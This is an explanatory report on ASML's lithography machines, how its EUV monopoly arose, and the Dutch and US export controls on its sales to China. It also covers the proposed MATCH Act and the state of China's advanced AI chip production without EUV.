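# ASML and the export controls on chipmaking machines

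## What ASML makes and why it has no rival in EUV

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The electronics company Philips and the chip-equipment maker ASMI founded it in Eindhoven in 1984, and its headquarters are now in nearby Veldhoven. It is the only company that sells machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, including those that train and run AI systems. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 governments have also restricted the sale of some of its older machines there.

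A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries up to billions of switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. Factories called fabs make many chips on each round silicon wafer, building them up in patterned layers. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, the photoresist, and projects onto it the pattern from a plate called a mask. A finished chip takes dozens of these rounds, according to VerWey (2024) in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a history written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or node, by a length such as "7 nm" (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), but the number is no longer a measured size.

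In export policy, people often loosely call ASML a chokepoint. Strictly, an input is a chokepoint only if chipmakers cannot do without it, very few suppliers sell it, a government is able and willing to restrict it, and replacing it would take a long time. A monopoly gives a government little leverage if buyers have a workable substitute or will have one in two years. Later sections test ASML against these conditions, but the physics of its machines and the history of the company already give some indication of how badly chipmakers need the machines and how long a newcomer would take to make them.

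### Why the wavelength matters

The finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula that physicists call the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines, so roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the photoresist, the angle of the illumination and corrections to the mask. Chipmakers try to lower k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. A value of 0.3 is demanding but realistic for a factory.

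| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.3 | Half-pitch at the limit, k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

The middle row agrees well with the 13 nm resolution that ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists for the standard EUV machines. That resolution corresponds to a k1 of about 0.32.

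Immersion DUV machines are the most capable form of the older deep ultraviolet lithography. A laser shines through the mask, and a column of glass lenses shrinks the image onto the wafer. A layer of water sits between the last lens and the wafer, because in air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. These optics stand more than 1.2 metres tall and weigh over a tonne, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, and making them bigger would have gained little. Because k1 was also near its minimum, the only remaining way to improve resolution was to shorten the wavelength.

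Fabs can get below 36 nm with DUV by multi-patterning, which prints one fine layer through several coarser exposures. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV, and every extra step adds cost and another chance of a defect. At 7 nm, EUV is therefore more a commercial necessity than a physical one. This matters for export controls because a fab without EUV can still make 7 nm chips, though at higher cost.

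High-NA EUV machines, ASML's EXE series, use the same light as ASML's earlier EUV machines but have a wider aperture. They can print lines 1.67 times finer, which in principle fits about 2.8 times as many features into the same area. Future AI chips would have more transistors and fewer layers that need two EUV exposures. However, *The High-NA EUV Lithography* (Lo Magro, 2026) describes the optics as anamorphic, meaning that they shrink the pattern more in one direction than in the other. With masks of the present size, each exposure therefore covers only half the usual area. The largest AI processors fill nearly all of the usual area, so their designers would have to divide them or stitch two exposures together.

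High-NA adoption has begun on a small scale. In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship a logic chip in high volume with High-NA, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). The chips were a subset of a line of Core Ultra processors. Intel used High-NA only for specific layers, which it had also qualified on standard EUV machines, so the product did not require High-NA. In memory chips, SK Hynix had received its first EXE:5200 machine by October 2025, according to Moomoo's *ASML Holding Q3 2025 earnings conference call* (2025). ASML expected larger High-NA shipments only from 2028, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese-language record of the same call. For now, standard EUV machines matter more to AI than High-NA machines do. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of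 the leading AI processors, remains the largest buyer of the standard machines, as Lapedus (2026) reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*.

### Inside an EUV machine

No lamp or ordinary laser gives enough light at 13.5 nm, so ASML's machines make it from tin. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres across, through a vacuum at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A far stronger pulse then vaporises the disc into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons, and the plasma emits EUV light. ASML says the machine does this 50,000 times a second. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and reflects it onward. Hydrogen in front of the mirror keeps tin debris off its surface.

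Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the light must travel entirely in a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. No single surface reflects enough of the light, so the mirrors' makers stack very thin alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, whose reflections reinforce one another, as the trade journalist Paul van Gerven explains. Even a very good mirror loses around 30 percent of the light, and less than 3 percent remains after ten reflections, so the light source has to be powerful enough to compensate. The vacuum also caused problems, because many materials give off gas in it. In *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), the company's own account, Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, recalls having to reconsider which materials the engineers could use and how to clean them.

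The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern laid over it in a material that absorbs the light. The reflected light carries the pattern, and more mirrors shrink the image and focus it onto the wafer. The wafer sits on a stage that moves after each exposure so that the machine can print the next copy beside the last. Lo Magro writes that the stages in the High-NA machines float on magnets while laser instruments track their position.

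Each new pattern has to line up with the one beneath it. Overlay is the error in this alignment, measured in nanometres. If lines are 13 nm wide, an error of 5 nm would put a connection off target by more than a third of the line's width. Overlay matters even more in multi-patterning, where neighbouring lines in one layer come from separate exposures, so export rules use an overlay threshold to separate more capable DUV machines from less capable ones.

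### The suppliers behind ASML

ASML designs and assembles the machine but makes little of it. VerWey reports that ASML makes perhaps 15 percent of the machine in-house, that about 5,000 suppliers provide some 100,000 parts, and that the finished machine weighs around 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers. Most of those suppliers have competitors, but the monopoly depends as much on the few that don't as it does on ASML.

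The German company Zeiss supplies all the optics for the EUV machines, as it has for every ASML lithography system since the late 1980s. Trumpf, also German, builds the laser that fires at the tin. TRUMPF's *Flashes of light in a vacuum* describes the laser's five-stage amplifier as one of a kind. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML now owns, makes the rest of the light source. Wolff Zatezalo (2021), in *EUV light source engineers win Leibinger international award*, credits the team there with bringing the source up to working power. Outside the machine, VerWey's survey of the supply chain lists only two makers of the blanks for EUV masks, AGC and Hoya, both Japanese.

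A competitor would need more than a copy of ASML's design. It would also have to persuade Zeiss and Trumpf to supply a rival of their best customer, or else repeat decades of their work. When ASML was trying to go from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60 in 2022, Hofman found that the main difficulty was its suppliers' capacity. Four years later, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65. The dependence on suppliers also gives Germany and the United States some influence over the machines, because each has a company on its soil that makes a part no one else makes.

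### How the monopoly arose

EUV began outside ASML and the Netherlands. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first images in the mid-1980s, but when he presented them in 1986, his audience did not believe him. American national laboratories took up the idea a few years later. When the US Department of Energy ended funding for its EUV programme in the mid-1990s, Intel stepped in, and in 1997 formed a consortium with Motorola and AMD called EUV LLC. The consortium agreed to pay $250 million to three of the department's laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley, and its members received rights to the results in return.

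The consortium still needed a company to build the machines. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a briefing for the US Congress, put Nikon's share of the world market at 50 percent, Canon's at 29 and ASML's at 10, with the American firms together below 10. The consortium was negotiating a licence with Nikon at the time. Critics in Washington objected that research from public laboratories would destroy what remained of the American industry, and the Commerce Department openly described EUV as a chance to "regain leadership in international markets". In the end the government kept the Japanese companies out.

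ASML was the compromise. Intel wanted it in, to speed up the work, and some officials did not, since it too was foreign. ASML signed its contract with the consortium in June 1999, as Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) recorded. By VerWey's account it promised to build a US factory comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55 percent of the components of its future EUV machines from US suppliers, and to share what its European research programme had learned. (Some accounts apply the 55 percent only to machines sold in the United States.)

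ASML then bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography machines. Intel had long relied on the company but doubted that it could deliver EUV. The US committee that reviews foreign takeovers approved the deal in May 2001 after a long examination. According to ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001), the one condition was that ASML try in good faith to sell Tinsley, a subsidiary that polished optics, or else run it under restrictions. Tinsley brought in about 2 percent of the group's revenue, but its skills had military uses. ASML sold it to a Massachusetts company that December (ASML, 2001). With the rest of the group, ASML became the largest lithography company in the world.

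It is debatable how much the exclusion of Nikon and Canon decided the outcome. The former head of EUV LLC, quoted by VerWey, later wrote that it "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment". But the Japanese companies had their own state-backed EUV programme, and Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003 partly to keep Nikon committed to the technology. Both companies had also spent years on methods that failed, Canon on X-rays and Nikon on electron beams. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. In 2001 suppliers had promised machines for $15 million to $20 million each. By the time Nikon quit, the price had reached $120 million, and no one had yet used one to make a commercial product. Most likely, exclusion delayed both companies, and the delay made the later spending harder to justify.

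In July 2012 ASML announced a programme under which its biggest customers would buy shares in the company and pay for research (ASML 2012). Intel was the first to join. TSMC followed in August, and ASML closed the programme three weeks later when Samsung joined.

| Customer | Stake in ASML | Price of the stake | Research funding over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | about €2.5 billion | €829 million |
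| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

ASML passed the entire €3.85 billion from the share sale on to its other shareholders, although VerWey presents the programme as the answer to a shortage of cash. Of Intel's research money, only €277 million was for EUV, while €553 million was for machines to handle larger wafers, 450 mm across, which the industry later dropped. The customers therefore put much less into EUV than the total of more than €5 billion that people often get by adding up the two money columns. The shares carried no vote except in rare circumstances. The programme gave ASML a steady contribution to research, advance orders from Intel, and a sign that the three leading chipmakers were all counting on the same supplier. ASML's chief executive at the time, Eric Meurice, promised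 that the results would be "available to every semiconductor manufacturer with no restrictions".

The light source was still far too weak. In October 2012 ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, and it completed the purchase in 2013. The target was 250 watts, enough to print 125 wafers an hour, and the engineers reached it only after many setbacks. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, 22 years after ASML began work on EUV and 13 years later than Benschop had once predicted. A follower might not need 22 years, because it would already know that EUV works, but ASML took that long even with help from the best optics company in the world, support from American laboratories and customers who paid part of the cost.

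Only some of these events put American technology into the machines. The customers' investment brought in money, and the withdrawal of Nikon and Canon removed competitors. The consortium gave ASML access to the laboratories' inventions. Silicon Valley Group brought engineers and a site in Wilton, Connecticut, where ASML staff have since worked on the High-NA machines. Cymer brought the most technology, because it makes the light source, the part that defines EUV, and also makes light sources for DUV machines.

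VerWey argues that the 55 percent promise guaranteed enough American content to bring the machines under US export controls, though the officials who asked for it were thinking about taxpayers' money and jobs. The promise was made in 1999, so it is weak evidence of what a machine contains today. Hofman's list of the modules ASML was buying from the United States in 2022 is better evidence: the droplet generator, sensors, stages, and the handlers that move the masks. The US bases its legal claims over ASML's sales on parts like these.

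### Canon's nanoimprint machines

Apart from Chinese efforts to build lithography machines at home, the nearest thing to a competitor is Canon's FPA-1200NZ2C, launched in October 2023, which prints without projecting an image. An inkjet lays down droplets of liquid resist on one field of the wafer. The machine presses a template into the liquid, which fills the template's pattern, then hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. The wavelength of light therefore doesn't limit the detail it can print. Patsnap, a patent-data company, gives the narrowest line as 14 nm and equates that with the 5 nm node. Shilov (2023) wrote at the launch, in *Canon Prepares Nanoimprint Lithography Tool To Challenge EUV Scanners*, that the machine can in theory challenge EUV on resolution alone.

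Slow sales suggest that something other than resolution held buyers back. Almost a year passed before Canon (2024) announced a delivery, to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium. *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool* (van Gerven, 2024) called it the first official sale, and the institute wanted the machine for research and prototypes. Tom's Hardware's *Canon delivers first nanoimprint lithography tool to US institute* reported that chipmakers had been sceptical of both the machine and the method.

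Canon specifies overlay of 4 nm or better for its nanoimprint machine, which in the worst case is more than a quarter of the width of a 14 nm line. Patsnap's figure of 2.5 nm for a single machine would still be close to a fifth. Throughput is also low. Patsnap gives 90 wafers an hour for a cluster of four stations, while one EUV machine reached 125 with a 250-watt source. A fab could make up for the low speed by buying more stations if they are cheap enough. Defects are probably a more serious problem. The template touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can spoil the field and can also damage the template, which then stamps the same flaw into every field that follows. Public figures on defect rates are scarce, and a chipmaker would need good ones before trusting the method with an expensive processor.

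In February 2026, Canon announced a process that draws on its nanoimprint experience to smooth wafer surfaces, with equipment due in 2027 (Canon, 2026). The equipment would work alongside lithography machines rather than replace them.

In December 2025 the US Commerce Department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up that wants to produce EUV light with a free-electron laser (van Gerven, 2025, *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*). The laser would replace the tin source in ASML's machine and leave the mirrors, stages and other parts unchanged.

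## Who decides what ASML may sell to China

The Netherlands and the United States both claim authority over the sale of ASML machines to China. The Netherlands, like any state, can control exports from its territory, and it does so by requiring an export licence. The United States claims authority because the machines contain American parts and technology, even if they never pass through America. Since 2019 the two governments have mostly settled matters by negotiation. The United States has pressed for restrictions, and the Netherlands has adopted many of them under its own law. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would set a deadline for such negotiations and extend US controls to machines from allied countries if the negotiations failed.

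### The Dutch licence

The Netherlands licenses exports under an EU regulation on dual-use goods, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. The regulation has a common list of goods that need a licence to leave the EU, but each member state decides on its own exporters' applications. Most of the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that adds items only by consensus. Russia is a member, so it can block additions.

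EUV machines were on the common list before the present dispute began, but immersion DUV machines fell just outside it. The list covered machines that could print features of 45 nm or less, as calculated by the Rayleigh formula with a k1 of 0.35. For an immersion machine, 0.35 × 193 / 1.35 gives 50 nm. The calculation did not account for multi-patterning. When the Dutch government decided in 2023 to control the better immersion machines, it relied on a clause that lets a member state add goods to its own list for public security.

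If a Chinese fab orders an NXT:1980i, one of ASML's older immersion machines, ASML checks whether the model is on the EU or Dutch control lists. If it is on either, ASML applies to the Dutch customs service for a licence. The foreign ministry considers who the buyer is, what the fab will make and whether the machine could have a military use. The trade minister can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it before the machine leaves. Spare parts and software may need licences too, so Dutch control can continue after delivery. Neither the other EU member states nor the European Commission can vote on the application.

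### The American claim

ASML must also work out whether US export rules apply to the order. These rules can apply to a machine made in Veldhoven in two ways.

Two American rules can bring a foreign-made machine under US export controls. The de minimis rule depends on the share of the machine's value that comes from controlled American parts and software. For goods going to China, the threshold is usually 25 percent. The foreign direct product rule can apply if American technology or software was used to make the machine, or to make the equipment in the plant that built it. Newer versions of this rule can also apply if the machine contains a chip made with American technology. Nearly every fab uses American equipment, and every lithography machine contains chips, so these versions could cover nearly any lithography machine.

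The first route failed in the case that started the dispute. In 2018 the Dutch government had licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that US officials had audited the machine, hoping to block the sale themselves, and had found less than 25 percent American content. They had to persuade the Dutch government instead, and it did not renew the licence when it expired in 2019. ASML's 1999 promise to buy American components had evidently not given the US government an automatic veto.

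The US Commerce Department can change by regulation how much controlled American content brings a foreign-made machine under its export rules. In October 2023 it lowered the threshold to zero for certain immersion machines going to fabs that make advanced chips, so any controlled American content was enough. It made an exception for machines that the exporting country itself controls.

The government deciding whether ASML could sell the NXT:1980i to China changed twice in a year. Until November 2023, ASML could ship the machine there without a Dutch or American licence. It then needed an American licence if the buyer made advanced chips. In September 2024, the Dutch government regained the decision by adding the model to its own control list. The American exception then applied, and ASML sent its licence applications to The Hague.

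A Dutch court might not accept the American claim, but ASML can hardly ignore it, because the company depends on its American sites and suppliers. The Commerce Department can fine ASML or cut off its supply of American parts.

### The controls from 2019 to 2025

| Date | Who acted | What the measure covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands, under US pressure | EUV: the licence for a Chinese order lapsed |
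| October 2022 | United States | American equipment for advanced fabs in China, and Americans' work for those fabs |
| January 2023 | United States, Netherlands, Japan | An unpublished understanding on chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Immersion DUV from the NXT:2000i upward |
| November 2023 | United States | NXT:1970i and 1980i, for advanced fabs |
| Around New Year 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:2050i and 2100i: partial withdrawal of licences already granted |
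| September 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:1970i and 1980i: licensing moved to The Hague |
| December 2024 | United States | 24 more types of equipment, with an exemption for goods from the Netherlands and Japan |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment |

The October 2022 rules affected ASML mainly through its staff. They barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The December 2024 rules extended the foreign direct product rule to much more equipment but exempted countries whose own controls Washington considered adequate. As with the 1980i, the Dutch government kept the power to decide what ASML could sell by having similar rules.

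The Dutch rule of 2023 applies to immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, and the later American rule to those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm. Both use "dedicated chuck overlay", the alignment error between two layers printed by the same machine with the wafer on the same stage. This is the most favourable case, since errors grow when different machines print the layers. Overlay, which matters most in multi-patterning, differs between the old and new models, whereas regulators could not sort them by wavelength or aperture because the models share both.

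The first threshold, 1.50 nm, was just below the 1980i's specification of about 1.6 nm, so Chinese fabs could still buy a machine only slightly less precise than the restricted ones. TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips on immersion machines of that generation, which made the threshold a poor boundary between advanced and ordinary chipmaking. The 2.4 nm threshold covered both the 1980i and the 1970i.

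### What the MATCH Act would change

Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced their version on 13 April. The act would replace much of this case-by-case bargaining with a rule for all of China.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) treats equipment as a chokepoint if US rules can reach it and no "country of concern", such as China, makes enough of it at comparable quality to meet 75 percent of such countries' combined current demand. Quality is comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would consider the Chinese tool at least as good a choice as the market leader's, after weighing factors such as cost, speed and reliability. A Chinese lithography machine that worked but was slow and often broke down would not meet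 this standard, so ASML's machine would stay on the list of chokepoints.

The Senate bill puts all immersion DUV machines on the list, so they would not have to go through this test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), Baumgartner's original bill, also lists them all, "regardless of overlay". Either version would remove the thresholds for immersion machines, so a Chinese fab that makes simple chips for cars could no longer buy even an older one. Both bills exempt existing fabs in China that belong to companies based elsewhere, which would help firms such as Samsung and TSMC.

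Certain Chinese companies would face a wider ban, covering nearly any item that US rules can restrict. The Senate bill names five chipmakers: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Baumgartner's original bill also names ten companies that make chipmaking equipment, including SMEE, China's lithography company. Both versions apply to affiliates and joint-venture partners, so that a company could not avoid the ban by buying through a subsidiary.

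The bill also covers servicing, which includes repair, calibration, software updates, training and advice, whether in person or remote. ASML would need a licence to do this work at the listed companies' fabs, and the authorities would refuse the licence as a matter of policy. The next section discusses whether that would disable the machines.

The allies would have 150 days from enactment to adopt controls with the same practical effect. If the Netherlands did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to ASML's machines, either directly or by forbidding the use of essential American components in machines for China. The component ban could be very effective against ASML because its DUV light sources are American. The de minimis threshold would also be zero. If the Dutch later adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own, but would have to reimpose them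 if the Dutch relaxed theirs.

Karen Freifeld of Reuters wrote in April that the first House version had alarmed the industry in America and abroad. Baumgartner replaced it with a milder text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Senate bill | House bill, original | House bill, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
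| Licences to export | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Immersion DUV | All machines | All machines, whatever their overlay | Machines matching entries in the US control list |
| Chinese firms named | 5 | 15 | None |
| Licences for servicing | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Licence required, policy unclear |
| Expiry | None | After 5 years | After 5 years |

A presumption of denial lets officials make exceptions. The substitute requires a licence for servicing but does not tell officials to refuse it. A later clause on reporting requires them to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which may mean the presumption of denial for exports. ASML's service business in China could depend on how officials interpret that phrase.

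The substitute probably still covers most or all immersion machines. It refers to the lithography entry in the US control list but omits one of that entry's conditions, which widens the substitute's reach. It no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, although it would still cover any advanced fabs they run in China. If Washington extended its controls, the Commerce Department would have to write to the chief executives of the affected companies, including ASML's, setting out their obligations and the penalties.

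### The dispute over who should decide

The bill's sponsors say the present controls have gaps. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), an announcement from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, Senator Pete Ricketts describes a "patchwork" of restrictions on particular companies, which he says Beijing evades by using front companies. This is a good argument for a countrywide rule, because officials in The Hague or Washington may not know who controls a buyer or where a machine will end up after delivery, but they can easily tell that it is going to China.

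The sponsors also complain that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their foreign competitors. The complaint is fair for machines that etch or deposit thin films, where American companies compete with Tokyo Electron of Japan. It applies less well to lithography, where no American company competes with ASML any more, so ASML's sales take no business from an American rival. The American firms can still object that they lose Chinese revenue while ASML keeps more of its own.

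The House substitute also protects commercial interests by forbidding the government to give allies extra time in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. This lends some support to ASML's suspicion of the security case. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive since April 2024, argued in September 2024 that the American demands had become more economic in motive and harder to present as a matter of national security. His predecessor, Peter Wennink, warned in January 2023 that China would eventually develop the machines itself if it could not buy them. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, repeated this warning in October 2026. After retiring, Wennink said that ideology was driving the debate more than facts were. ASML has a large financial interest in these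 arguments, though that does not make them wrong.

The Dutch government objects mainly to who would make the decision. Stanciuc wrote that a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, said, "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy." Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, adds that the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, in June 2026, partly hoping to convince Congress that it was a reliable partner.

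Ministers from three different parties have presented the controls as a Dutch decision about Dutch security. Liesje Schreinemacher, a liberal, announced the first DUV controls in March 2023 in a letter to parliament that named neither China nor ASML. Reinette Klever, of Geert Wilders's nationalist Freedom Party, took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i in 2024 and added the measuring equipment in 2025. Sjoerdsma belongs to D66, a progressive liberal party. Their description is legally correct, but most of the important Dutch restrictions came after American pressure or followed an American rule. The Dutch government has had considerable freedom over timing and detail, but much less over whether to restrict the machines.

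It is also looking for support in Brussels. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to the Dutch news site IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The EU cannot grant or refuse ASML's licences, and the European Chips Act of 2023, which subsidises chipmaking in Europe, did not change that. But since 2023 the EU has also had an Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate against a country that uses trade to force a policy on a member state. Retaliation would need the support of a large majority of member states, some of which may not want a trade conflict with Washington over a Dutch company. US tariffs put separate pressure on ASML, although American chipmakers would bear much of the cost of a tariff on machines they cannot buy elsewhere.

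ASML has great influence with the Dutch government. In early 2024 the company signaled that it might expand abroad, because it worried about housing, crowded infrastructure and Dutch plans to limit the immigration of skilled workers. The government responded with Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion package for housing, transport, education and the electricity grid, mostly in the Eindhoven region. A minister who tightens export controls therefore restricts a company that the same government has spent heavily to keep in the country.

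China has protested at each step, usually blaming the United States and urging the Dutch to respect free trade, but its own trade measures have mattered more. Days after the Netherlands published its DUV rule in mid-2023, China announced licensing for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The day after the American rules of December 2024, it banned sales of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. In October 2025 it adopted a version of the American de minimis method, claiming authority over some foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. This could have affected ASML, whose machines contain powerful magnets. China suspended the October rules a month later as part of a trade truce.

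### The bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the substitute by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, after Baumgartner had amended it once more (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June he also filed a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year, so members often attach other bills to it. His amendment kept the 240 days and directed American officials to consult allies when they drew up the list of chokepoints (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By August the bill was in the Senate's version of the defence bill, and conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep it in the final text (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

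In early December the outcome was still open. Darroch reported that Congress was due to vote later in the month, and that Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington. A controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips to China had strengthened calls for tighter controls. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who expects Congress to keep restricting chip technology, said the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+. Bills that the present Congress has not passed lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce theirs.

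## What the restrictions prevent and what they do not

Supporters of the controls argue that China cannot make advanced AI chips in quantity without EUV machines, and the evidence so far supports them. The evidence for the restrictions on older DUV machines is weaker, because Chinese fabs bought many of these machines while governments were still tightening the rules. It is harder to say how long the machines would run without ASML's help, or how soon China could replace them.

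### Making advanced chips without EUV

An immersion DUV machine can print lines about 80 nm apart, measured from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. To bring them closer together, fabs use self-aligned double patterning. The fab prints temporary lines 80 nm apart and coats them with a thin film. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on both sides of each line, and then removes the lines. The remaining walls are 40 nm apart and serve as a stencil for etching the layer below. In quadruple patterning, the fab repeats the process with the walls as the new temporary lines, which reduces the spacing to 20 nm.

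The result is a set of straight parallel lines. A circuit needs gaps in these lines, so the fab makes further exposures to cut them, and each cut has to land within a few nanometres of the right place. For less regular patterns, the fab divides the design among several masks and prints them one after another.

The extra exposures reduce the share of good chips. If 99.5 percent of chips survived each exposure, for example, a fab that printed ten layers with one exposure each would end with 95 percent of its chips good (0.995^10). With four exposures per layer, it would end with 82 percent (0.995^40). The forty exposures would also take about four times as much machine time as the ten, so a fab without EUV needs many more DUV machines for the same output.

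SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, showed in 2023 that it could make this work. It made the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, without EUV. heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes the processor as the first chip from a Chinese process in the 7 nm class. The process, N+2, is reportedly a close copy of one that TSMC had already run without EUV.

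SMIC's next process, N+3, is more advanced. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, identified it in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. In 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared the same family of processors with a chip from TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV for some layers. It found that the two processes have about the same transistor density, but SMIC's needs far more multi-patterning and is less mature and more expensive. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC uses quadruple patterning on the tightest layers and saved space by redesigning the transistors and their contacts. N+3 is still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, which both date from 2020.

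SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips that work. 3DTested quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights as expecting "significant yield challenges" with N+3. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's latest AI processors were usable, up from 20 percent a year earlier.

Yields on phone chips overstate how well the process works for AI chips, which are larger and so more likely to contain a defect. The research group Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of Kirin-sized chips (137 square millimetres) work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same density of defects. Huawei seems to have responded by using smaller pieces of silicon in its AI processors. The Ascend 910C of 2025 combined two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. On Epoch's assumptions, the smaller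 size would roughly double the share of working pieces, from 18 to 35 percent, but each piece has less room for transistors.

Demand for SMIC's advanced chips exceeds its capacity to make them. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). The restrictions have therefore helped SMIC's business, since Chinese chip designers have few alternatives.

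### The gap in computing power

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The fuller version of the study, also from Epoch AI, measures this power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million would equal 23 million. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips would be much less powerful on average.

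Satellite images provide separate evidence of the gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to study one of the largest AI data centres in China, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around four buildings and calculated, from how much heat the units could remove, that the buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing. From Huawei's chip sales at the time each building opened, they inferred that the three buildings already running held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together, these chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

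Even at the top of that interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of the capacity of Colossus 2. But the production estimate is a better guide to the national gap than a comparison of single sites, since China could spread its chips over more sites. Horinger's capacity may also overstate how much China can manufacture itself. Epoch reports that many 910C chips contain memory from South Korea and silicon from TSMC, which Huawei obtained through another company, Sophgo, despite the controls.

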